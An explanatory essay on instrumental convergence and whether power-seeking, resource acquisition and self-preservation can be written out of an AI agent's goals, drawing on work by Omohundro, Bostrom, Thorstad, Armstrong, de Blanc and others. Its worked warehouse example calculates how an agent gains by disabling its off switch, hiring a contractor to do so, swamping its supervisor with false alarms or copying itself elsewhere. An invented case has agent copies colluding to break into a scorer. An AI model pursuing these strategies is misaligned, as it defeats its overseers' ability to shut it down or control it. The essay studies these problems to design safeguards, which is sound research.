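# Can power, resources and self-preservation be specified in an AI agent's own ontology?

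## What would it mean to write power-seeking out of an agent's goals?

Instrumental convergence is the idea, in AI safety research, that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate steps useful. A machine built to cure diseases and one built to sort parcels both do better with more money, computing power and time in operation. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits the idea chiefly to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and observes that many if not all of the proposed steps are ways of gaining or keeping power. The fear is that a capable agent would take these steps at people's expense, even though nobody had asked it to.

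Designers could leave an agent's goals roughly as they are and remove the dangerous steps it would take to achieve them, which is a more modest plan than getting the goals exactly right. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examines whether people can build smart agents that have limited impact and do not seek power on their own, without first solving the whole problem of aligning them with human interests. Arbital's *Averting instrumental pressures*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes the most ambitious version, a general method for preventing pressures such as resisting shutdown from ever arising. The entry presents this as a hope and offers no such method.

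Any method would need a definition of power, resources or self-preservation that a program can apply. The form this definition must take depends on how the agent represents the world and how it chooses actions.

### How an expected-utility agent chooses

The usual idealisation starts from a world-model, the agent's internal account of its surroundings. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), a world-model lists the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take and the observations it can make. It also gives probabilities for the starting state, for the state that follows each action, and for what the agent will observe in each state. The agent's ontology is the set of states, objects and properties in which the model is expressed.

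A utility function, which is separate from the model, defines what is good by giving each possible outcome a number. The agent also has a prior, the probabilities it gives to possible worlds before it has any evidence, and it revises these as it makes observations. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation the agent might meet. An expected-utility maximiser follows the policy with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

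Suppose a delivery robot gets one unit of utility per parcel and can take the stairs or the lift. The stairs let it deliver 10 parcels for certain. The lift lets it deliver 14 if it works and 2 if it jams, and the robot estimates a 20 per cent chance of a jam. The expected number of deliveries by lift is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 2 = 11.6, so the robot takes the lift.

Most choices have consequences over many steps. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models these with a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and each state carries a reward. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. At γ = 0.9, one parcel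 a day for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 parcels now.

Tarsney calls expected-utility maximisation a substantive assumption, and he doubts the argument that optimisation must turn every capable agent into an expected-utility maximiser. But the assumption leaves open what the agent's goal is, and most formal proposals for removing power-seeking start from it.

### The warehouse agent

Consider an agent that runs a warehouse. It has a budget for hiring vehicles and buying supplies, a set of access keys that open doors and software systems, and an off switch that a human supervisor controls. Its utility function counts parcels delivered and nothing else. (The figures that follow are illustrations, not measurements.)

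Such an agent may want more money, in the sense that it gives a higher expected utility to plans that include getting it. With a larger budget, the agent can still carry out every plan it could before, since it can leave the extra money unspent, and it can also carry out some new ones, such as hiring a second forklift. Its best plan is therefore at least as good as before. The same is true of a key to a locked aisle, since the agent doesn't have to use it. So the agent has some reason to get the money or the key, unless doing so means giving up too many parcels.

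Suppose the agent delivers 100 parcels a day, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and at the end of each day there is a 10 per cent chance that the supervisor switches it off for good. If the agent simply works, its value V satisfies V = 100 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 526. If it spends the first day disabling the switch, it delivers nothing that day and 100 parcels every day afterwards, which is worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. Disabling the switch is therefore worth about 374 more discounted parcels than working. Under standard expected-utility theory, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explains, an agent is rationally required to get round a shutdown instruction if doing so has the higher utility.

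This result depends on how patient the agent is. At γ = 0.5, the same calculation gives 182 for working and 100 for disabling the switch, so the agent leaves the switch alone. The two options have equal value at a γ of about 0.76. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) shows more generally that a misaligned agent gains by removing human control when its discount factor is above a threshold.

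Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that being useful for a goal doesn't make something likely to be pursued. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. This seems right, and it explains the damage in the warehouse example, where the agent values only one thing and so has nothing to weigh against the extra 374 parcels. Thorstad thinks that systems trained on vast stores of human text are much less likely to be so single-minded. He may be right, but designers who would rather not depend on the agent having learned other values can deliberately add a counterweight by writing power-seeking out of its goal.

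### Two places to put the exclusion

The switch does not appear in the warehouse agent's utility function, so in one sense the function already "gives power no value". The agent derives the switch's value of 374 parcels by planning. A safeguard therefore has to cancel this derived value, which deleting words from the goal will not do.

The first of the proposal's two forms adds a term to the agent's utility function. If designers add a penalty of 400 parcels for disabling the switch, the value of the plan to disable it drops from 900 to 500, below the 526 the agent gets from working, so the agent goes back to work. The wording of the term matters even in this small example. A penalty that applies whenever the switch stops working, whoever caused it, would give the agent a reason to guard the switch against everyone else, and it would want more keys to do so.

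Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a deeper change to the agent's preferences. He would train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would rank one ten-day plan against another but have no preference between a ten-day plan and a thirty-day one. He proves that, under some further conditions, the agent then ignores how likely it is to run for any given length of time, so it gains nothing from staying on. The proposal addresses only shutdown, and extra money and extra keys would still help the agent within a run of any given length.

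The other form puts the exclusion in the agent's prior: designers could give zero probability to every world in which tampering with the switch has any effect. The agent would then expect to lose 100 parcels by tampering for a day, with the switch still functional afterwards. It would value that plan at 426 and working at 526, so it would choose to work. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the agent learns in one world-model and plans in an edited copy of it.

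These forms can lead to the same behavior. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare two gamblers facing a coin toss. One is certain that the coin will never land heads. The other has ordinary beliefs, but its reward is fixed at some constant c if the coin lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds, the second because nothing it does can change its reward if heads comes up. More generally, let Z be the event that the first agent is certain won't happen. The second agent values a policy at c times the probability of Z, plus the probability of not-Z times the value the first agent gives that policy. If the agent cannot affect the probability of Z, then c and both probabilities are the same for every policy, so the two agents rank all policies identically.

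Armstrong and O'Rourke prove the equivalence only for "unriggable" events, such as a coin toss, whose probability does not depend on the agent's policy. This is a serious restriction for power-seeking, because whether the warehouse agent disables its switch does depend on its policy. Suppose its utility is fixed at c whenever it disables the switch. With c = 0 it keeps working, since 526 is greater than 0, and with c = 600 it disables the switch at once. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the choice of c, and a fixed utility is no longer guaranteed to have the same effect as a disbelief. Designers have to examine the two forms separately for money, keys and switches.

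### The agent's own ontology

Both forms contain a phrase like "disables the switch", which has to be replaced with something that can be used in a calculation. Armstrong and O'Rourke's framework uses an indicator, a function that takes a complete history of actions and observations and returns the probability that the event happened in that history. Their methods are attractive because designers can use them without understanding the rest of the agent's reward, but someone still has to write the indicator, and a general safeguard needs one for "gained power".

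The designers also have to write the goal in the terms of the agent's model, because the agent evaluates its goal on the futures that model predicts, not on what the designers had in mind. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treats utility functions as defined on the possible states within the agent's ontology, and concludes that a programmer who assigns utilities by hand must be able to understand that ontology. This is usually possible when the programmer designed the ontology, but it may not be when the agent learned it from experience.

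Suppose the warehouse agent's designers built its model themselves as a list of 200 numbers, and the seventeenth is 1 when the switch works and 0 when it does not. They can then easily write a penalty that subtracts 400 if the agent's action changes the seventeenth number from 1 to 0. If the agent instead learned its model from camera footage and delivery logs, there may be no single number that tracks the switch.

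Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses an agent meant to make diamonds to separate two kinds of ignorance that make a goal hard to specify. Designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know (carbon atoms, each bonded to four others) but not know where diamonds appear in the agent's model. The second problem is clearest in AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its sensory data. Designers can read what such an explanation predicts, such as the next bits from a webcam, but there is no general rule for counting diamonds from its inner workings.

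If the term is defined on the webcam data instead of the model, the agent could satisfy it by manipulating the camera's view. An agent rewarded for seeing diamonds can do well by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the camera, and a warehouse agent penalised for seeing a broken switch could put up a photograph of a working one. De Blanc rejects the approach for a similar reason. Designers care about changes in the world, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for those changes.

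The designers' knowledge does not help if the agent's model lacks it. Armstrong and O'Rourke mostly assume that the agent knows the true world-model, but they add that where its estimate differs, the designers must apply the methods to the estimate. If the agent wrongly believes that cutting the power to aisle 4 disables the switch, it has an incentive to cut the power. A correction based on the real wiring diagram would not remove that incentive.

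### Three tests for a definition

A usable definition must cover the dangerous cases without blocking ordinary work. For the warehouse agent, the dangerous cases include disabling the switch, paying a contractor to disable it, and copying its own program to a computer the supervisor cannot reach. Arbital warns of the "nearest unblocked neighbor", the next-best strategy that a block misses. Ordinary work includes buying pallets, charging a battery and borrowing a key for one shift, each of which is strictly an acquisition of resources. Blocking everything would be easy, but the agent would then be useless. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an extreme way to make an agent indifferent to part of its world, which is to delete every utility from its planning model, but this also disconnects the agent's actions from its goal. Thorstad points out that most people pursue some money,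 few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity. A definition that ignores these differences of degree will probably either block ordinary work or allow dangerous behavior.

The agent must also be able to compute the definition from the states, actions and probabilities in its own model, in the time it has. "Undue influence over the supervisor" fails this test until someone specifies which quantities in the model make it up. Formal measures of power seem to avoid this problem, because they use only what the agent could reach and how well it could do from there. Their difficulty is more likely to be computation time, since finding the best policy for even one goal is hard in a large model.

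Finally, the definition has to keep its meaning when the agent's model changes. In de Blanc's example, an agent has a goal that refers to atoms, then adopts a quantum model that may contain no atoms. Smaller changes can also cause trouble. According to Arbital, an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent the things in its goal well before it discovers new physics. The warehouse agent might begin with keys as separate objects and a switch as a single number, and later combine both into one network of who can open, start or stop what. If the penalty still refers to the seventeenth number, and that number no longer tracks anything, the agent can disable the switch without incurring the penalty, and the plan is worth 900 parcels again.

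## Do the dangerous strategies share anything a definition could use?

A penalty on one switch is easy to write once designers know which number stands for the switch, but a general safeguard also has to cover money, keys, computing power and things nobody has thought of yet. Designers could list these things, or they could describe a role, such as "whatever helps with most goals", and let the agent work out from its world-model what fills it. A list is easy to check but leaves out anything its writer didn't think of. A role can cover those missing cases, though it may also include a lot of harmless activity.

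### Two lists and the reasons behind them

Later writers mostly start from the list of "drives" that Omohundro (2007) gave in *The Basic AI Drives*. These are tendencies that an AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. He says such a system will tend to model its own operation, improve itself, clarify its goals and express them as a utility function, and behave like a rational economic agent. It will also tend to protect that utility function and the system that measures it, protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

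Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave on the paper, explains the reasoning with a chess-playing robot. The robot has a strong reason to improve itself because a better algorithm improves every later game. A change that subtly altered its goals would do harm for just as long, so it also has a reason to study itself and make its goals explicit before changing anything. Inconsistent preferences are wasteful because someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. The robot guards its utility function because working for another goal would be a waste as judged by its present goal. It has a reason to avoid being unplugged, since it could then play no more chess. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, which help with almost any goal.

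Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, has a shorter list, and he is careful to give exceptions.

| Strategy | Why it helps | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can act for its goal later. | Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy. |
| Goal-content integrity | An agent that keeps its present final goals will go on working towards them. | Changing a goal may win the trust of others, or save the cost of storing a part the agent will hardly ever use. |
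| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions. | The agent has reliable expert advice, or learning costs more than it brings in. |
| Technological perfection | Better methods turn the same inputs into more of what the agent values. | Developing and adopting the technology costs too much. |
| Resource acquisition | With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal. | The agent has no cheap way to gather resources, or rivals already hold them. |

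A modest goal does not necessarily remove the last of these reasons. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32. Each check adds less confidence than the one before, but the agent continues if it has no better use for the resources.

Omohundro and Bostrom list kinds of activity, not objects, and whether an act belongs to one of these kinds depends on the agent's goal and circumstances. "Technological perfection" is no easier to compute than "undue influence". To exclude the activities on either list, designers have to name particular things or state what the activities have in common.

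### Resources as whatever widens the agent's choices

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical account of the common element, which is that resources enlarge the set of actions an agent can take. The model divides the universe into separate regions, each of which is in some state at each step. The agent chooses an action for each region, and that action fixes the region's next state. The agent also has a pool of resources, which it can divide among the regions or hold back. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. For example, putting a forklift in aisle 4 lets it lift a pallet there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones, and any returned or new resources join the pool for the next step.

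A strategy is feasible if, at each step, the agent has the resources for that step's action. The agent chooses the feasible strategy with the highest utility, which is the sum of the values the agent gives to the final states of all the regions. Extra resources never rule out a strategy and may make new ones feasible, as with the warehouse agent's larger budget.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, so that nothing that happens there changes its utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for that region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something more. They prove three theorems:

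1. If a cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves free, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The agent loses nothing by doing so.
2. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without taking anything from this one. If a cheap lunch provides the resources for a plan worth more than u, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
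3. Suppose the agent does care about the region, but its state can change the agent's utility by at most Δu. If the plan elsewhere is worth more than u + Δu, every optimal strategy still takes resources from the region.

Suppose another firm keeps forklifts in a yard beside the warehouse. In figures that are again invented, the agent can deliver at most 100 parcels with its own equipment and 130 with the neighbour's forklifts, which it can collect without lasting loss. If it is indifferent to the yard, all its best plans take something from there. The same holds if the state of the yard matters to it by at most 20 parcels, because 130 is more than 100 plus 20. At 40 parcels the threshold is 140, which is more than the agent can deliver, so the third theorem no longer applies.

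The paper also works through a toy "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of places marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns that place into an X. It can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, with some regions counting for more than others. If a region counts for nothing and there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits, or all but one. If the region does count, the agent still doesn't leave it alone, but sets its bits to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0.

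Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the first two theorems plausible but not very new. His example is that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He adds that designers presumably choose how much the human region counts. If they make it count for a lot, the agent will want to move resources into it, which is not obviously bad. This is a fair criticism of the theorems as predictions of catastrophe. But the agent would still rearrange the region to suit its own measure of value, so people's safety would depend on the designers having chosen that measure well, and removing power-seeking was supposed to reduce that dependence.

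For a definition, the most important part of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is its starting point, a given set of resources with rules for which actions each resource allows and which actions produce it. Their notion of a resource is very general and can include a technique as well as a quantity of energy. But regions affect one another only through the resource pool. If the warehouse agent wins the supervisor's trust and she becomes slower to use the switch, the model treats winning that trust as a gain only if the modeller has already entered trust as a resource. The theorems describe what an agent does with resources after someone has identified them.

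A definition could identify resources by their role in the model, where a resource is anything that makes a new action possible when the agent adds it to its pool. An agent could test for this if its world-model already separated its holdings from everything else, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics has no built-in boundaries between regions. They can represent self-preservation only crudely, by stipulating that certain states leave the agent with no action that has an effect.

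### Why lists leak

The main weakness of lists is the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, also calls the "nearest unblocked strategy".

For the warehouse agent, ordinary work was worth 526 parcels and disabling the switch was worth 900. Suppose there are three other ways round the switch:

- The agent pays a contractor to disable it. This takes a day and a fee worth 50 parcels, so the plan is worth 850.
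- The agent sends the supervisor so many false alarms that she never reaches the switch. This takes up a fifth of each day, and 80 parcels a day for ever are worth 800.
- The agent copies its program to an outside computer. This takes two days, and the supervisor may switch the agent off at the end of the first, so the plan is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 900 = 729.

If the designers penalise disabling the switch, the agent hires the contractor. If they penalise that too, it sends the false alarms, and after that it copies itself. It returns to ordinary work, which is worth 526 parcels, only when the list covers every plan worth more. Running for ever with no risk of shutdown is worth 1,000 parcels, so the agent prefers any unlisted way to remove the risk that gives up fewer than 474 parcels. Heavier penalties do not help, because they do not apply to unlisted plans.

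Omohundro expects the same pattern when designers try to stop a system from improving itself. If they keep it away from its own machine code, it will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they give it something like revulsion at changing its code, it may build proxy agents to run the changed computations, or add an interpreted layer on top of the code and change only that. A rule against guarding the switch would not cover copies and proxies. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, describes these as a form of self-protection, since losing one copy matters less when many are running in different places.

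More careful drafting would close some gaps, but designers who list forbidden plans are trying to predict the plans of an agent that may be better at planning than they are. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to playing a very strong chess program. A weaker player can't predict its next move but can confidently predict that it will win. Bostrom likewise thinks we can predict that an advanced agent will pursue the convergent values but not which actions it will choose, some of which might depend on undiscovered physics.

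### Why roles overreach

Designers can define a role without foreseeing particular plans. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* proposes using a simple test to divide the possible strategies into a class X and everything else. If the best strategies for most simply describable goals are likely to fall inside X, X is a convergent instrumental strategy. "Staying in operation" would be one such class, and it would include the contractor, the false alarms and the outside copy without anyone naming them.

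It would also include charging the battery, so a ban on gaining resources would prevent charging too. Suppose the designers forbid every action that adds to the warehouse agent's resources, and its battery lasts two days. The agent then delivers 100 parcels on each of those days and stops. With the same discounting and risk of shutdown as before, this is worth 100 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 181 parcels, compared with 526 for ordinary work.

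Limiting how much power an agent gains might be better than banning any gain, but a limit requires a scale. Turner and colleagues provide one with POWER, which measures how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. However, Tarsney observes that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. A scale would also not distinguish good uses of power from bad ones. Thorstad notes that an agent seeking a better position from which to achieve its goals may want to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

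The word "most" raises another difficulty, because designers have to decide which goals to count. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent with randomly drawn desires and asks whether it is more likely to choose a given act than if it picked at random from its options. He concludes that most of Bostrom's items, including survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology and resource acquisition, fail even this weak test. According to Thorstad, the tendencies that pass are keeping options open, keeping one's present goals and leaving less of the future to chance.

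A single choice with nothing after it may be a poor test of strategies meant to improve later choices, such as acquiring money to use later. Yet taking later choices into account does not support every strategy on the list. It does support keeping options open, but that may not even favour taking control from people. Gallow argues that taking control could remove options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

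Random desires may also be the wrong ones to count. Thorstad gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers gives a logically possible set of values, but this doesn't show that he could easily have ended up with them. Similarly, a strategy may help with most conceivable goals and still be useless for nearly all the goals that training is likely to produce. Designers who define power by "most goals" have to choose which goals to include and how much each one counts, and the definition will cover different strategies depending on those choices.

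Counting options has a related problem. Thorstad imagines "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in freely but can never leave. Dreamland can contain far more states than a room full of useful equipment, so a definition that simply counted reachable states would treat entering Dreamland as a gain in power. Thorstad uses the example against theorems that infer power-seeking from such counts, but it is an equal problem for a definition. If designers reply that all those states are alike, they need a way to tell which differences between states matter.

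### Useful for a goal, or pursued by an agent

Bostrom claims that certain things would help with many goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. He adds a third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that many agents would pursue these things far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the case for existential danger needs the third claim, and that the leading arguments and theorems don't establish it.

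Even if Thorstad is right, an exclusion can be useful, since designers may want a safeguard against an agent that is only possibly dangerous. But his distinction between usefulness and pursuit affects what a definition should measure. An agent can estimate from its world-model how useful a situation is for a goal. Whether it pursues that situation also depends on what else it values and how much it will sacrifice. A definition based on usefulness alone doesn't distinguish a monthly salary from the proceeds of a robbery. To do that, it would have to include the harm to other people.

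John Wentworth and David Lorell took a more hopeful view in 2025, arguing that instrumental goals are a different and friendlier kind of goal than final goals. In the warehouse, for example, an agent whose final goal was to own forklifts might spend the whole budget on them and fill every aisle. An agent that wants forklifts only to deliver parcels has a reason to stop when the aisles are getting crowded, because the rest of its plan also needs money and floor space.

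Designers might be able to use this by permitting acquisitions that leave room for other aims and restricting those that do not. But the limits in the example protect only what the agent's own plan needs. The neighbour's yard is not part of the plan, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's second theorem applies to it in full. Disabling the switch also doesn't interfere with any other step towards delivering parcels. The friendliness could replace an exclusion only if it extended to other people's plans.

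### A break-in to study the scorer

An invented case can test both kinds of definition. Suppose designers test several copies of an agent, supposedly isolated from one another, and score them with a program on another company's computers. The copies set up an unauthorised message board and use it to plan a break-in at the other company. They take no money or computing power there, because they only want to learn how the scorer works. A list of money, computing power, energy and keys would cover the break-in only if its writer had counted access to another company's systems as a key, and it would probably miss the message board. Omohundro predicts that even a chess robot would try to break into other machines, and Bostrom's cognitive enhancement includes gathering information, so their broader categories fit better. A role definition would cover the access and the board, since both could help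 with many goals. But knowing how one scorer works helps mainly with that one evaluation, so what the copies wanted might not count as power. If designers widened the role to include any information that helps with the current task, a rule based on it would also forbid an agent to read its instructions.

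## What happens to a definition when the agent's world-model changes?

Designers have to state a list or a role in terms of some world-model, and a capable agent will replace its model when it finds a better one. De Blanc calls the resulting problem an ontological crisis. The agent's goal refers to states or objects in its old ontology. If these have no clear counterpart in the new ontology, the agent cannot plan until the goal has a meaning there.

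In one example of a goal stated in terms of atoms, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how the atoms there move. When the agent adopts a quantum model, the region is as warm as before, but the goal may no longer refer to anything in the agent's model.

### Resources under new physics

A list of resources has the same weakness. Omohundro's list includes matter and free energy, and designers with a Newtonian model could penalise the agent for every kilogram of matter and every joule of energy above some allowance. Matter and energy are separate totals in that model, but in a relativistic model a mass m at rest has an energy of mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram. If the agent counts this energy towards its allowance, a single pallet takes it over any limit set with batteries in mind, and it can no longer do ordinary work. If it counts only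 energy it can readily use, someone has to decide which energy qualifies.

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. How much work an agent can get out of a gas depends partly on what it knows about the molecules, so an agent that adopts a finer model may have more free energy without acquiring anything.

Arbital calls the general difficulty "unknown substrate". More careful wording doesn't remove it, because designers can only write definitions using the physics they know. Defining something by its role, such as "whatever makes new actions possible", helps somewhat because the definition doesn't mention matter. But role definitions still refer to states and actions, which a new model may divide up differently. A power score that averages over many goals can change just because one state has been split into two.

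### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc proposes a way for the agent to translate its goal. He works with a simple kind of ontology called a finite state model. At each step the agent outputs one of m motor symbols, such as "move left", and receives one of s sensor symbols, such as "at the left end". The world is in one of n states, which the agent does not observe directly. The next state depends probabilistically on the current state and the motor symbol, while the sensor symbol depends only on the state. The model has an n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each motor symbol x, which gives the probability of each transition between states. It also has one s × n output matrix A, which gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state.

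Suppose an agent's designers have assigned a utility U(i) to each state i of its old model, O₀, and the agent then adopts a new model, O₁. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the new states back to the old ones and uses U ∘ φ to value the new states. The map is stochastic, so it gives each new state j a probability φᵢⱼ of corresponding to each old state i. The utility of j is the average of the old utilities weighted by these probabilities, Σᵢ φᵢⱼU(i).

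The map should depend only on the structure of the two models. If they are identical apart from the labels on their states, it should match the states one to one, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. De Blanc therefore adds a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and requires that each model can simulate the other. To simulate action x in the new model, the agent translates the new model's state into the old model with φ, applies T₀ˣ, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. This should give nearly the same result as applying the new model's own matrix, T₁ˣ. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁.

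He measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). This is zero when the distributions P and Q are the same, and it grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under P. Adding up the divergences over the columns of each matrix, he chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(His printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrices the wrong sizes to multiply. The sensor terms above follow his description in words.)

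Readers on LessWrong, a forum where much of this work appears, objected to the approach. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asks why de Blanc uses this particular divergence, which changes when P and Q trade places. The sum includes both directions of translation and so treats the two models alike, which partly answers the question, but de Blanc doesn't argue for the measure over others. Another reader thinks that changing ontologies involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms is premature. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

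### The corridor

He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and its sensors tell it only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc used a hill-climbing program, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small improvements. It found several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

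| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows what one new cell corresponds to. The new end cells match the old end cells, and the new middle cell corresponds about equally to the two old middle cells. A utility of 1 at the old right end becomes a utility of 1 at the new right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

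The simulation is less accurate in the middle. In the new model, moving right from cell 2 always leads to cell 3. The same move in the old model also leads to cell 3, but φ⁻¹ translates old cell 3 into new cell 3 with a probability of only 0.283, against 0.715 for new cell 4. This one prediction adds log₂(1/0.283), or about 1.8 bits, to the sum. De Blanc observes that mapping from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the initial information. That is true at the ends, but by his figures new cell 3 maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

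The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that descriptions of these crises usually use cases where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve them. The corridor is such a case, because the agent's sensors report the right end directly.

### A prohibition in the middle of the corridor

A prohibition on one of the middle cells is a harder test, which De Blanc does not try but which can be worked out from his matrix. Suppose the designers put a penalty of 1 on old cell 2 and nothing on the other cells. The penalties on the five new cells are then 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, the second row of the table. The designers forbade one cell, but the agent ends up with one forbidden cell and one half-forbidden cell. Even an agent that knows exactly where it is gets the half-penalty, because φ handles uncertainty about what the rule means as if it were uncertainty about where the agent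 is.

A penalty that is roughly halved in translation can be too weak to deter the agent. In the warehouse, the penalty of 400 parcels was barely enough to stop the agent from disabling the switch. Suppose the old model has a single number for the switch, while the new one has separate states for "switch broken" and "switch working but signal blocked". If the blocked signal corresponds to the old "disabled" state with probability 0.503, the penalty for blocking it is 201 parcels. Blocking the signal is then worth 900 − 201 = 699 parcels, more than the 526 from ordinary work, so the agent blocks it. The original penalty would have needed to be about 743 parcels to deter the agent after translation.

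Designers could use much larger penalties from the start, but translation also spreads a penalty to states they never meant to forbid. Suppose the agent returns to the four-cell model and translates its penalties back with φ⁻¹. Calculated from de Blanc's published figures, the penalty is now 0.851 for old cell 2 and 0.142 for old cell 3, which was always permitted. On the warehouse scale, a penalty of 400 on cell 2 would fall to 340, too small to offset the 374 parcels the agent gains by disabling the switch. Cell 3 would get a penalty of 57. An infinite penalty would be worse, since every state with even a tiny probability of corresponding to the forbidden one would also get an infinite penalty.

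*Extension & Universality* (2015) suggests a test that would catch the blocked signal. An agent should want a change to its ontology only if its best choices stay the same when projected back onto the old ontology. The post presents this as a rough idea that still needs a precise statement. The test can't be an absolute rule, because some choices ought to change. If the agent believed that cutting the power to aisle 4 disabled the switch, and then learns that it doesn't, a penalty on cutting the power no longer has a purpose.

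De Blanc also suggests that designers could write the utility function for one ontology and have a program translate it into a family of others before they turn the agent on. They could then look through the translated penalties and correct any suspicious value, such as 0.503, by hand. This seems worth doing, but it covers only the ontologies the designers thought to include.

### New sensors and new motors

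The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. De Blanc treats both sets of symbols as fixed properties of the agent's body and leaves their replacement to future extensions of the method. This gap might be minor for most goals, but it is large for power, since gaining power often means gaining a new way to act or observe.

Suppose the warehouse agent obtains a code that lets it send commands to the building's security system. Its new model has one more motor symbol, "send command", and two versions of each old state, one with the code and one without. The sum that de Blanc minimises compares the new and old transition matrices for each motor symbol, but the old model has no matrix for "send command". Under all the old actions and sensors, the two versions of each state behave identically. The criterion therefore gives no reason to map them to different old states,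 so any penalty will be the same for both, and the agent can acquire the code without increasing its penalty.

Designers could include a "send command" action in the old model and mark it as unavailable. But they would then have to anticipate every new ability, which defining power by its role was meant to avoid.

### Defining the goal on percepts

An agent's possible sensor readings, or percepts, may stay the same when its world-model changes, so designers could define its utility function on percepts alone. *Ontology identification* explains that AIXI works this way because its reward is a sensory signal. AIXI can replace a Newtonian hypothesis with a quantum one without having to redefine its utility function, since both hypotheses predict that signal.

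If a definition is written in terms of percepts, the agent may manipulate them, as with the photograph of a working switch. Power creates two more difficulties. Much of an agent's power doesn't show up in its percepts. For example, a master key that the agent never takes out of a drawer looks the same on camera as a key that fits nothing. And when an agent gains power by getting access to more cameras, its set of possible percepts changes too, so percepts don't provide a fixed basis for the definition in exactly the cases that concern designers.

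### Never leaving the first ontology

Another reply, from a LessWrong discussion of ontological crises, is that a properly built agent would never have one. If designers state both the prior and the utility function in the same ontology, everything the agent can believe is a hypothesis in that ontology. Surprising observations may make the agent more and more confused, or, if its prior is rich enough, it may find a way to explain them in the original terms. In both cases, the utility function still applies without change.

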